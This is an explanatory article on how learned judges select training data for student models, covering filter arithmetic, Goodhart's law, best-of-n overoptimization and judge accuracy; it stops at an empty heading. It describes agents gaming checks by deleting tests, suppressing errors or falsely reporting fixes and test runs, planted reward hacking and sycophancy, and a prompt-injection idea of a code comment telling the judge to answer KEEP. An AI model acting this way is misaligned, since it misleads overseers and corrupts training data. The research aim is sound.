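# When a learned judge selects a student model's training data: how filtering can go wrong

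## How a judge chooses a student's training examples

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It learns from examples which token to write next. The first examples are texts written by people, but for later stages of training, developers increasingly use examples written by models. Much of that output is wrong or useless, so developers use a judge model to decide what to keep. The judge's decisions only approximately match what the developers want. Another model, the student, then learns to imitate whatever the judge kept.

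Much recent work of this kind trains agents, which are models that carry out a task by running commands, reading the results and choosing the next step. A single coding task can show the whole process.

### One bug, eight attempts

Suppose a calendar library's function for adding a year to a date crashes on 29 February. Developers give the bug to a teacher, the model whose work may become training data, and let it try eight times, each in a fresh copy of the code. Each attempt produces a trajectory, the full record of reasoning, commands, tool results and final answer. The teacher picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ. Three find the faulty line, fix it and run the tests. Two wrap the function in code that suppresses the error and returns nothing. One deletes the test that exposes the crash. One works out the cause but runs out of steps before writing the fix, and one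 keeps repeating the same steps without making progress.

A judge now reads the eight records against written instructions and either marks each one keep or drop, or gives it a score that is compared with a threshold the developers set. Suppose it keeps the three sound repairs, the unfinished diagnosis, and one of the two attempts that swallow the error, because that attempt's closing message describes a thorough fix. That last verdict is a false accept. Dropping one of the sound repairs would have been a false reject. The five kept records and those kept from thousands of other tasks form the training set.

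The student learns from this set by supervised fine-tuning, which means further training of an already capable model on examples of the output its developers want. At each position in a trajectory, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts it to give more probability to the token that the teacher actually wrote. Hao, He and colleagues (2026), in *INTERLOCK*, give the quantity that training pushes down, which in simplified notation is

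loss(θ) = − average over kept trajectories of Σₜ log p(zₜ | q, hₜ; θ)

Here θ stands for the student's adjustable parameters, q for the request, zₜ for the token at position t and hₜ for everything in the trajectory before it. A position adds 0.69 to the loss if the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.9. The sum runs over the tokens that the model wrote. Tool results stay visible as context, but the student does not learn to produce them. *RubricEM* (2026), a recipe for agents that use search, masks tool results so that the model does not memorise what the search returned.

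The judge's verdict affects this formula only by determining which trajectories are averaged over. A rejected trajectory contributes nothing, so the student in the example never learns from this data that deleting a test is bad. Within an accepted trajectory, every teacher token has equal weight, so the tokens in a mistake at step four count as much as those in its correction at step nine.

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, many trajectories are sampled from a teacher, and the student is trained to imitate the ones the judge accepts. The teacher may be a stronger model or an earlier copy of the student. Hao and colleagues used the student as its own teacher, training each of two models on its own accepted attempts.

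### Fixed programs and trained judges

Developers could check attempts to fix the calendar bug without a judge, by writing tests, hiding them from the teacher and keeping every attempt that passes. This would be a rule-based check, which is a fixed program that runs tests or compares an answer with a key. Anyone can read its code to see what it verifies, but it doesn't check anything its author left out. A judge is a trained model that follows instructions in ordinary language, so it can assess things that no one knows how to program a test for, such as whether a diagnosis follows from the evidence. But nobody can tell from its parameters what it will accept. The term "automated verifier" covers both rule-based checks and judges.

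Early versions of the method used fixed rules. In 2017 Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced expert iteration for the board game Hex. A neural network learned to imitate the moves that a slower search had found, and the improved network then guided the next search. Zelikman and colleagues applied a similar loop to language models in 2022 with STaR. A model wrote out its reasoning on a question, a program kept the reasoning that ended in the known correct answer, and the model trained on that reasoning before trying again. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues used the name rejection-sampling fine-tuning for a version on school mathematics problems, which also filtered solutions by checking them against the answer key.

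Soon afterwards, large developers reported using learned filters themselves. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes typically sampling 10 to 30 answers per prompt and keeping the one that a learned scoring model rated highest. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 describes a filtered set of about 600,000 reasoning examples. For some of these, an earlier DeepSeek model judged the answers against references. Several of the 2026 recipes below come from teams with members at Alibaba, Meituan and ByteDance.

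A fixed program is easier to trust than a learned judge, which makes errors. The most obvious reason to use a judge anyway is that much useful work has no single correct answer. Hao and colleagues built tasks such as closing a payroll, planning a charging network and writing the protocol for a farm trial. Many different sets of files would satisfy such a request, and a program that compared them with one reference answer would reject most of the good ones.

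An answer key also doesn't show how the agent reached its answer. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ClawTrack* that a filter which checks only outcomes cannot distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky success, so it lets poor demonstrations into the training pool. Some evidence suggests that this harms the student. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of judging by written criteria, reports a software engineering case where selection by such criteria clearly beat selection by final test score alone.

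There is too much text for people to do the judging. Hao and colleagues' two models completed 32,370 attempts averaging about 84,000 tokens each, or some 2.7 billion tokens. At three words to every four tokens and 250 words a minute, one person working full time would need nearly 70 years to read them all.

### Recipes of 2026

A recipe must specify what the judge sees. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attempt each of 1,535 command-line terminal tasks twice. The judge, gpt-5.6-luna, then read the full record of each attempt but did not see whether it had passed the task's tests.

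The judge is instructed to check whether the record is coherent, with each action connected to its result, whether the agent uses the information in files, logs and error messages, and whether the sequence of steps contains work worth imitating. A plan in the agent's reasoning does not count as evidence that the agent carried it out. One or two malformed commands are not grounds for rejection if the agent notices and recovers. The judge must reject any attempt whose core solution relies on leaked answers, tampers with internal state or bypasses the interface that the task prescribes. For every record, the judge returns KEEP or DROP, a short reason, and two to four pieces of evidence from the trajectory.

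The judge does not count failure at the task, by itself, against a trajectory. Zou and colleagues kept 2,852 of roughly 3,070 attempts, about 93%, although the same teacher passed only half of a random sample of 100 tasks. If that rate held across the whole set, at least 1,300 of the kept trajectories, nearly half of the training data, failed the tasks' own tests. The student still improved from 41.6% to 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of terminal tasks. New tasks and a strong teacher also contributed to that gain, and a filter that discards 7% of its pool is unlikely to account for much of it.

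Hao and colleagues instead use a judge that never sees the trajectory. It receives the request, the files from before and after the attempt, and a rubric hidden from the agent, with a median of 30 criteria per task. It also has a terminal, so it can open the files and write a short script to recompute a total that a reader would have to take on trust. About 41% of all criteria require this kind of recomputation, and another 44% require inspecting content. The judge marks each criterion pass or fail, and a trajectory enters the training set only if it passes every required criterion.

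To measure how much the terminal helped, the researchers filtered the same pool of attempts again with the same judge model and rubrics, but gave the judge a fixed text description of the files instead of a terminal. The student trained on the text-only judge's choices passed 13.2% of tasks on AutomationBench, a benchmark of business software tasks, slightly below its 14.3% before training. The student trained on the terminal judge's choices passed 18.3%. A fixed program grades AutomationBench, so preferences shared by the selecting judge and a grading judge cannot explain the difference. The terminal judge wrote only 11% more tokens per attempt than the text-only judge.

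That judge was not reliable on every point, even though it ran code. In one payroll task, an attempt passed all 29 criteria, but a separate audit by the researchers found that it had withheld tax at 19.5% where the rules required 22%. The employee was to receive $77.28 on gross pay of $96, instead of the correct $74.88. An attempt like this qualifies as a training example under the rule that all required criteria must pass.

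Other recipes combine a view of the process with a check on the result. Wu and colleagues keep trajectories that both succeed and reason well, and their judge grades each turn of the agent's work on four scales from 0 to 1:

turn score = g × (0.4e + 0.4i + 0.2v)

where g is alignment with the goal, e efficiency, i use of information and v verification of results. Since g multiplies everything else, an efficient step toward the wrong goal scores zero. The weights also have a less comfortable consequence: a turn that is perfect on the other scales and verifies nothing still scores 0.8. Verification is also where Wu and colleagues found agents weakest across all the models they tested. Training on trajectories chosen this way raised the share of tasks solved within three tries by 10 to 19 points over training on randomly chosen ones. That comparison credits the outcome check and the process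 grades jointly.

In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested filters on behaviour and outcomes, separately and together, for agents that learn to train other models. One filter removes trajectories that show bad habits, such as training on too little data, and the other removes those whose final model did not measurably improve. The student scored 5.8 before training, on a scale where 100 means matching the official instruction-tuned versions of the models. It reached 30.7 with the behaviour filter, 26.1 with the outcome filter and 53.3 with both. The test covers only twelve combinations of model and benchmark, and a single benchmark supplies more than half of the gap between 30.7 and 53.3. The size of the advantage from using both filters is therefore uncertain, but its direction agrees with Wu and colleagues' case against outcome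 checks alone.

Judges also select training examples whose output is visual. The pipeline in *3DCodeFactory* (2026), for programs that draw three-dimensional objects, gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of several criteria for appearance, fidelity to the specification and function. It kept 5,045 of 13,312 runs, and the average score rose by 0.121, to 0.791. Because the filter selected on these same scores, the average would have risen even if the remaining drawings were no better.

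*MetaCurate* (2026) also uses a judge to improve the filter that selects the data. The judge compares coding trajectories in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders, and a second model keeps rewriting the filter until the filter's scores rank the pairs better. A new version replaces the old one only if it orders significantly more of a fixed set of pairs correctly. A systematic preference in the judge's comparisons would therefore carry over into every later selection.

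### Goodhart's law inside a filter

All these recipes use a score as a proxy for true quality, meaning what the developers want. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

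*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. Its basic model is a filter. Someone has a goal G but can observe only a measure M, and permits every state of the world in which M reaches some threshold c. When a judge selects training data, a state of the world is a trajectory, M is the judge's score, and G is the trajectory's true quality.

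Regressional Goodhart requires only a noisy measure, M = G + error. Suppose the judge marks the calendar repairs out of ten and is often off by a point in either direction. More of the attempts that score nine will have been marked too high than too low, so their true quality averages less than nine. The selected attempts are still better than the pool they came from. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable because it affects every inexact measure.

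In the extremal form, selection picks cases unlike those in which the measure worked. Among ordinary attempts, agents that run more tests tend to produce better repairs, and a judge may well have learned this pattern. If the developers then draw eight thousand attempts instead of eight and keep only the top scorer, they may get a trajectory that runs one passing test two hundred times. Zou and colleagues guard against a version of this by telling their judge to give no credit for waiting, repeated polling or mechanical loops.

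Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene on a sign of quality. For example, careful attempts tend to produce both a sound repair and a closing list of the tests the agent ran, so the list is a fair sign of quality. If developers then instruct the teacher to end every attempt with such a list, scores rise but the repairs don't improve. Gao and colleagues gave their teachers guidance aimed at the habits their filter removes, and the share of trajectories that passed the filter rose from 42% to 56%. The average number of training rounds that improved the model also rose, from 3.05 to 3.32, so at least part of the gain was real.

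Researchers differ on what counts as causal Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers are often long, so a learned scorer comes to favour length, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better. Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, selecting on a misread correlation is regressional or extremal unless someone intervenes. That distinction is hard to apply to a filter, because training a student on the selected answers changes how it generates later ones.

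In the adversarial form, another party knows about the measure and has its own aims. Someone who publishes trajectories for others to train on could plant an instruction in a code comment for the reviewing model to answer KEEP. A teacher with its own goals could likewise write for the reviewer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this form out of its experiments because the models of 2022 were too weak for such strategies, and warned that its results might not hold for models that could carry them out.

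Only the adversarial form requires someone to act against the developers' wishes, and that someone need not be the student. Reinforcement learning scores the student's own attempts during training, whereas a filter finishes selecting examples before training starts. Suppose a judge has accepted 1,000 repairs, and 150 of them include a report of a passing test run that never happened. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the frequencies in its data. If nothing in the context distinguishes those 150 cases, the student will learn to report tests it hasn't run about 15% of the time, without planning to mislead anyone.

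## What selection does to the training data

A student model tends to reproduce the frequencies in its training data, so a filter affects the student by changing those frequencies. Simple arithmetic is enough to calculate much of that change before training starts.

### The arithmetic of a filter

Let p be the share of bad trajectories in the pool. Suppose the judge accepts a good trajectory with probability φ and a bad one with probability ψ. Out of the whole pool, the filter then keeps a fraction (1 − p)φ that is good and a fraction pψ that is bad, so

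good share after filtering = (1 − p)φ / ((1 − p)φ + pψ)

The formula is easier to read as odds. Before filtering, the odds of good to bad work are (1 − p) to p, and the filter multiplies them by φ/ψ. A judge that accepts 90% of good work and 10% of bad work multiplies the odds by nine. This raises the good share from 50% to 90% in a pool that is half good, but only from 5% to 32% in a pool that is 5% good, so most of the training data in the second case is still bad. A judge that accepts 9% of good work and 1% of bad work produces the same mixtures but keeps only a tenth as many trajectories.

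A single value of ψ can hide important differences among bad trajectories. Suppose a teacher makes 1,000 attempts at tasks like the calendar bug. Of these, 300 are good, 680 fail in ordinary ways, and 20 exploit the judge, for example by ending with a message that describes a thorough fix the teacher didn't make. The judge accepts 90% of the good attempts, 10% of the ordinary failures, and all 20 exploits.

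| Kind of trajectory | In the pool | Kept | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 300 | 270 | 30% | 75.4% |
| Bad in ordinary ways | 680 | 68 | 68% | 19.0% |
| Exploits the judge | 20 | 20 | 2% | 5.6% |
| Total | 1,000 | 358 | 100% | 100% |

By most standards this filter works well. The good share has risen from 30% to 75%, and the judge accepts only 88 of 700 bad attempts, or 12.6%. But the share of exploits has nearly tripled, because the filter removed so much else. Exploits made up one in 35 of the bad attempts in the pool, and they make up nearly one in four of the bad attempts that remain. (How much bad data a student can tolerate, the breakdown point, is a separate question for a later section.)

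Developers might respond with a stricter threshold. Suppose the judge accepts only 30% of the good attempts and 1% of the ordinary failures, but still accepts every exploit. The filter then keeps about 117 trajectories, of which 77% are good and 17% are exploits. Compared with the looser filter, it keeps only a third as many good trajectories, their share of the data barely changes, and the share of exploits triples.

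### How far a filter can move the data

Filtering can multiply a behaviour's share of the data by at most 1/a, where a is the fraction of the pool that the filter keeps. The share after filtering is the fraction of the pool that both shows the behaviour and passes, divided by a, and that fraction can't exceed the behaviour's original share. In the example, a is 0.358, so the maximum factor is 2.79. The exploits' share grows by this full factor because the judge accepts all of them.

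The ceiling applies to good behaviour too. Zou and colleagues' filter kept about 93% of its pool, so it could multiply any behaviour's share of the data by at most 1.08. If half the attempts in that pool succeeded, the filter could not have raised the success rate above 54%, whichever 7% it dropped. A filter that keeps one trajectory in a hundred can shift shares much further in either direction, and could turn a habit found in 0.1% of the pool into one found in 10% of the training data.

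Researchers often measure the total shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new distribution P and an original distribution Q, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

where the sum runs over every possible trajectory x. For each trajectory, one takes the logarithm of how many times likelier it has become, and then averages over the new distribution. The result is zero if nothing has changed. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

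A filter makes every trajectory it accepts 1/a times as likely as before, so the average is log(1/a). OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the same result, writing the divergence as the negative logarithm of the probability that a sample falls in the accepted set. The filter in the example shifts the data by 1.03 nats, Zou and colleagues' filter by about 0.07, and one that keeps 1% by 4.6. If the judge's verdict on the same trajectory varies from one reading to the next, log(1/a) is an upper limit instead of an exact value. A judge that kept the worst 36% of the attempts would move the data as far as one that kept the best 36%, because the measure doesn't reflect whether the data got better or worse.

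Many recipes compare candidates with each other instead of using a fixed threshold. In best-of-n sampling, the teacher produces n candidates for a prompt and the developers keep the one with the highest score. This keeps one candidate in n, so it multiplies the share of any behaviour by at most n. The shift in KL divergence has its own bound:

KL(best-of-n ‖ original) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 8 the bound is 1.20 nats, and for n = 30, the upper end of what Meta described for Llama 3, it is 2.43. Keeping exactly the top eighth of all possible answers would shift the distribution more than best-of-8 does, by log 8, or 2.08 nats. Best-of-8 shifts it less because about a third of the time none of the eight candidates comes from the top eighth. The bound grows so slowly that, as OpenAI calculates, n has to be about 60,000 for it to reach 10 nats.

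Researchers long treated this expression as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the good answer with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when each answer is very improbable and scores rarely tie, as with long trajectories and a finely graded score. It can be far too high with a pass-or-fail judge, because drawing more candidates adds little once one has passed. With such a judge, the divergence can't exceed the logarithm of one over the pass rate.

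### The tilt towards easy tasks

A real pool of attempts comes from many tasks, and the teacher succeeds at some much more often than others. Suppose it makes 100 attempts at each of two tasks, and succeeds 90 times on one and 10 times on the other. A judge that accepts 90% of good attempts and 10% of bad ones keeps 81 good attempts and one bad attempt from the easy task, and nine good and nine bad attempts from the hard task. Half of the pool came from the hard task, but only 18% of the training data does, and half of those hard-task examples are wrong.

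*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found a bias toward easier problems in MetaMathQA, a well-regarded collection of model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems. Its makers sampled the same number of solutions for each problem and kept those with the correct final answer. The hardest of the five difficulty levels had the most problems in the original set but supplied only 10.5% of the kept solutions. For 51.1% of the problems at that level, the filter kept no solutions.

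Tong and colleagues fix this by setting a quota of correct solutions per problem instead of a quota of attempts. In one version, the teacher keeps trying until every problem has 40 correct solutions. In another, harder problems get more, up to 192. In both, the teacher stops working on a problem after a maximum number of attempts. Repeated attempts can solve most problems. A teacher with only 7 billion parameters solved 90% of a sample of test problems at least once when it had more than 100 tries at each. Across six benchmarks, students trained on these sets did better on average than students trained on a similarly sized set from ordinary rejection sampling.

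That experiment used an answer key. With a fallible judge, the quota method can admit mostly wrong answers on hard tasks. If the teacher succeeds at a task once in 100 attempts, and the judge accepts 90% of good attempts and 10% of bad ones, the filtering formula gives a set of accepted attempts in which only about 8% are good. Sampling until the quota is full would then add mostly confident wrong answers to the training set for the hardest tasks.

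The same tilt toward easy questions appears in models that reason about images. In *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) started from mathematical questions balanced across five levels of difficulty. After the model's answers were filtered against an answer key, just over half of the accepted answers came from the easiest level and almost none from the hardest. The accepted answers averaged 277 tokens, compared with 395 for the original ones. Some had fewer than ten tokens and no reasoning, but they passed because the filter checked only the final answer.

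Guo and colleagues tried two remedies for the tilt toward easy questions, both of which only drop or repeat accepted answers. Without either, one of their models averaged 41.0% on three benchmarks after five rounds of self-training. Capping accepted answers at four per question raised the average to 41.8%, and repeating the scarce answers until every question appeared equally often raised it to 42.8%. The gains may be modest because neither remedy adds new solutions to hard questions. The tilt also grew from round to round as selection was repeated.

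### Why a high score overstates quality

Even among attempts at a single task, regressional Goodhart makes the highest scores overstate true quality. Suppose the score is quality plus an independent error, both follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and the error averages zero. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* derives what follows:

average quality at score s = m + (s − m) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E))

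Here m is the average quality of the pool, Var(G) is the variance of true quality and Var(E) is the variance of the judge's error. If the two variances are equal, a candidate's expected true quality is above average by half as much as its score is. For example, if quality and error each have a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring of 8 candidates scores about 2.0 points above average, and its true quality is about 1.0 point above average. For the highest-scoring of 1,000, the figures are about 4.6 and 2.3 points.

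As selection gets stronger, the judge's scores overstate quality by more, but quality keeps rising too. If all judges erred this way, developers could select as strongly as their budget allowed and would only need to discount the scores.

This conclusion depends on how often the judge makes enormous errors. If its errors follow a normal distribution, which is light-tailed, enormous ones are extremely rare. An error of at least four standard deviations is about 700 times rarer than one of at least two. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

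Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out what happens in each case when one keeps only trajectories whose score exceeds a threshold t, and then raises t without limit. Their results assume that error and quality are independent. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected trajectories also grows without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, then

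E[G | G + error ≥ t] → E[G] as t → ∞

In words, the trajectories with the highest scores are no better on average than the pool they came from.

A higher threshold can select worse data, as a simplified case shows. Suppose one trajectory in a thousand contains a phrase that is unrelated to quality but adds 100 points to the score, and every trajectory without the phrase scores below 50. A threshold of 50 then selects exactly the trajectories with the phrase, and their average quality is the same as the pool's. A lower threshold, at which quality still determines most selections, would have selected better data.

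If the judge's errors are independent of a trajectory's quality, filtering by a score threshold can waste effort, but the selected set is on average no worse than the pool. This is because a better trajectory needs a smaller error in its favor to pass. Selection can make the data worse only if the features that earn undeserved points are correlated with worse work, as the exploits in the earlier example are.

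Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, which are judges trained to predict which answers people prefer. One of these scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and the scores were approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores and found nothing extreme. This suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed, because the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

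The independence assumption is more doubtful, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. They describe a judge that is exactly right about excellent and terrible work but noisy about everything in between. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But at a very high threshold, nearly everything it selects is middling work that it overrated, because large errors are more common than exceptional work.

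Many judges in current recipes return either pass or fail, or a score with a fixed maximum. These scores can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense. The equivalent danger is that exploits collect at the maximum score, as they did under the stricter threshold in the example of 1,000 trajectories.

### When more candidates give a worse winner

If independent normal errors were the whole story, true quality would never fall as n grows. In experiments it does. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the researchers used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences. They then used the smaller models as judges in best-of-n sampling. The large model's rating of the winners first rose and then fell, along the curve

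R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the judge's size and training data. A curve chosen from data up to n = 1,000 correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the decline comes from a dependence between error and quality, since the reward models they tested showed no sign of heavy tails.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize the most. The paper studies best-of-n as a way of choosing which answer to give a user, but the same answer would win if developers were choosing one for training.

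In a controlled experiment, a small language model wrote 60,000 responses to a single prompt, and a reward model scored them. The researchers set the true reward equal to this score except at the top of the scale, where they made the true reward fall as the score rose. As n grew, the average true reward rose and then fell.

Even a few candidates can include one from a small faulty region. If the fault affects the top 5% of responses, there is a 34% chance that at least one of 8 candidates comes from this region, and a 92% chance with 50 candidates. Best-of-n picks a response from this region whenever there is one. Drawing more candidates raises the winner's score further, into the range where true reward is lowest. Khalaf and colleagues tuned a softer selection rule for this problem, and from about n = 50 it gave 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n.

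A second experiment used faults that arose in training rather than faults built in by the researchers. Khalaf and colleagues trained judges with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a stronger reward model, and in some runs they added noise to 25% of the labels. The judges then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, true reward rose and then fell as n grew. In others, the judge's scores conflicted with true reward from the start, and the best policy was not to select at all. The experiment shows that ordinary training errors can cause a decline, but because these judges are tiny by current standards, it doesn't show at what n a strong judge would start to cause one.

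Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem under which the curve of true reward against n has at most one turning point. The curve can therefore keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or keep falling. The theorem is safest to apply to judges like the one in the controlled experiment, where true quality changes direction only once as the score rises. A judge that overrates work at several separate levels could produce several peaks.

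If true quality has a single peak as n increases, developers can easily find the best n, provided they can measure true quality on a sample of answers. They can then use that n, or keep n large and choose each candidate with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). The choice is nearly uniform when λ is small and approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ grows.

### Which faults selection amplifies

Overall quality can rise while one fault becomes more common. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, gives a condition for this. Let η(s) be the probability that a candidate with score s shows the fault. If η never decreases as s rises, the highest-scoring of k candidates shows the fault at least as often as a randomly chosen one, and its fault rate never falls as k grows. If η never increases as s rises, selection makes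 the fault no more common, and the rate never rises as k grows. The proof uses only the facts that drawing more candidates pushes the top score upwards and that the winner's fault rate is the average of η at that top score.

Suppose that 10% of the lower-scoring half of the calendar repairs suppress the error message instead of fixing the bug, compared with 30% of the higher-scoring half. A random repair has this fault 20% of the time. The highest-scoring of four random repairs comes from the higher-scoring half 15 times out of 16, so it has the fault about 29% of the time. If the rate were 20% in both halves, it would stay at 20% no matter how many candidates the teacher drew.

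Africa and Mani tested this on models they had deliberately given one of four faults. Some models reward hacked, meaning they scored well on a check without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing code that works only for the known test cases. Others were sycophantic and agreed with a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on risky financial advice leads to harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The rest relied on a spurious correlation between the word "ambiance" and favourable restaurant reviews.

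Each faulty model then produced answers to new prompts, and the researchers trained it further on those answers. They used five methods of producing them:

- **Self-confidence** draws three answers and keeps the one to which the model assigns the highest average log-probability.
- **Diverse decoding** generates three answers in different ways and lets a separate ranking model choose.
- **Multi-view consistency** keeps an answer only if it agrees with the model's answer in another format.
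- **Self-refinement** has the model revise its own draft.
- **Self-rewarding** has the model grade a single answer, and puts the grade in front of it.

Two further methods train the model directly to respond in the same way to a prompt with and without a misleading cue. The researchers count 602 runs: 482 with the five methods on models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, 40 with the same methods on 70-billion-parameter models, and 80 with the direct methods. (Their detailed results list 160 runs of the direct methods, which would make 682.)

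Across all methods, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%. Reliance on the spurious correlation fell in 50%, as it would by chance. Sycophancy fell in only 25%.

The proposition doesn't explain these changes, because the score curves were nearly flat. In most combinations of method and fault, the fault rate differed by less than 10 percentage points between candidates with high and low scores. Selection was also largely unnecessary for reducing the fault. One set of runs on reward hacking varied the number of candidates from 1 to 16. With one candidate, and so no selection, self-rewarding reduced the fault by 22 points, more than with any larger number. Self-confidence reduced it by 17 points with one candidate and by at most 19.5 points, with four.

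In a control experiment without scoring, the model wrote one answer per prompt, always choosing the most likely next token, and trained on all of its answers. A separate test used standard rejection sampling, in which an external reward model chose the best of several candidate answers. Each procedure had 20 runs per fault. The table gives the average change in each fault, in percentage points.

| Planted fault | Self-training without selection | Range across the five methods | Choice by a reward model |
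|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −7.1 | −27.7 to −1.5 | −6.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −0.8 | −5.3 to +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Spurious correlation | +1.2 | −3.9 to +2.5 | +1.7 |
| Sycophancy | −0.7 | −1.7 to +7.8 | +1.5 |

With the reward model, reward hacking fell in 13 of 20 runs, which could easily be chance (p = 0.26). Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0004), but its average increase was small.

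Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is a shift in the whole distribution of training answers, not the choice among candidates for each prompt. The new data differs from the data that planted the fault in its prompts, generation method and answer style, so training on it changes the model even without selection. The source of the answers also mattered. Replacing half of the training answers with ones from an unmodified 8-billion-parameter model doubled the reduction in reward hacking from 19.5 to 39.0 points. Answers from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model shrank the reduction from 24.9 to 2.4 points.

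This explanation is incomplete. Diverse decoding reduced reward hacking by 27.7 points, far more than self-training without selection did, and the difference was statistically significant. The method's ranking model or its unusual mixture of candidates must have contributed to the reduction.

Sycophancy is the exception because self-training alone left it almost unchanged, while four of the five methods increased it. Africa and Mani attribute this to how uniform the behaviour is. Sycophantic answers follow a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, whereas reward hacks take many forms. When they compared a small and a large model's answers to the same prompts, the answers diverged about ten times as much on reward hacking as on sycophancy. Checking whether samples agree with each other does not remove a fault that looks the same in all of them, and revising a flattering draft is likely to produce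 another flattering answer.

The evidence that selection itself increases sycophancy is weaker. The two methods with the largest increases, self-refinement and self-rewarding, don't choose among candidates. The score curves for sycophancy were also flat, so the proposition gives no reason to expect an increase from the methods that do choose. Only multi-view consistency increased sycophancy significantly more than self-training did in direct comparisons. The control also always took the most likely token, while most of the other methods sampled at random, which could account for part of the difference. The reward-model test is the most relevant to filters, and the proposition may well apply there. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, a model trained on their preferences will give such answers higher scores.

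The effect also depends heavily on the model. The five methods increased sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models before instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), but barely changed it in the instruction-tuned version. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking rose by an average of 23 points and did not fall in any of the ten runs, whereas in smaller models it fell on average.

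## Where judges and automatic checks make mistakes

Researchers estimate a verifier's acceptance rates, φ for good trajectories and ψ for bad ones, by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a set of trajectories.

### Judges against expert labels

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,302 attempts at web browser tasks by agents built on four language models. Six experts labelled whether each attempt succeeded. The paper compares their labels with the verdicts of 12 judges and the results of the tasks' own rule-based checks.

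Precision is the share of accepted trajectories that really succeeded, and recall is the share of successful trajectories that the verifier accepted (the same as φ). The rule-based checks had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%. The most precise judge, built on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. From a pool with 1,000 successful trajectories, the rule-based checks would therefore keep 559 successes and about 108 failures, while the judge would keep 831 successes and about 360 failures.

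Lù and colleagues argue that precision matters more than recall for a filter. Developers can often replace a falsely rejected trajectory by sampling again, but a falsely accepted one becomes an example for the student to imitate. This argument holds only if false rejects are spread fairly evenly across valid solutions. If a check always rejects one valid way of solving a task, sampling again won't restore it to the training data.

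Precision also depends on the pool's success rate, so a benchmark figure applies only to similar pools. It varies with the kind of task too. The GPT-4o judge's precision ranged from 63.0% on two of the five task collections to 94.6% on another.

Judges overestimated how often agents succeeded, and rules underestimated it. On WebArena, one of the five collections, the experts found that the GPT-4o agent had completed 42.3% of its tasks. The judge's figure was 50.0%, and the rules gave 25.6%. The rules also ranked an agent built on Qwen2.5-VL above the GPT-4o agent, although the experts had found the GPT-4o agent's success rate to be nine percentage points higher.

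The expert labels are also open to dispute. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 30 attempts that the experts had labelled successful and, under its own guidelines, counted eight as failures. When a second expert labelled part of the AgentRewardBench data, the two experts agreed on 89.3% of attempts. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), which covers 931 attempts at phone tasks, pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4%. A judge that matches human labels nine times in ten therefore agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other.

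### Where judges stand in 2026

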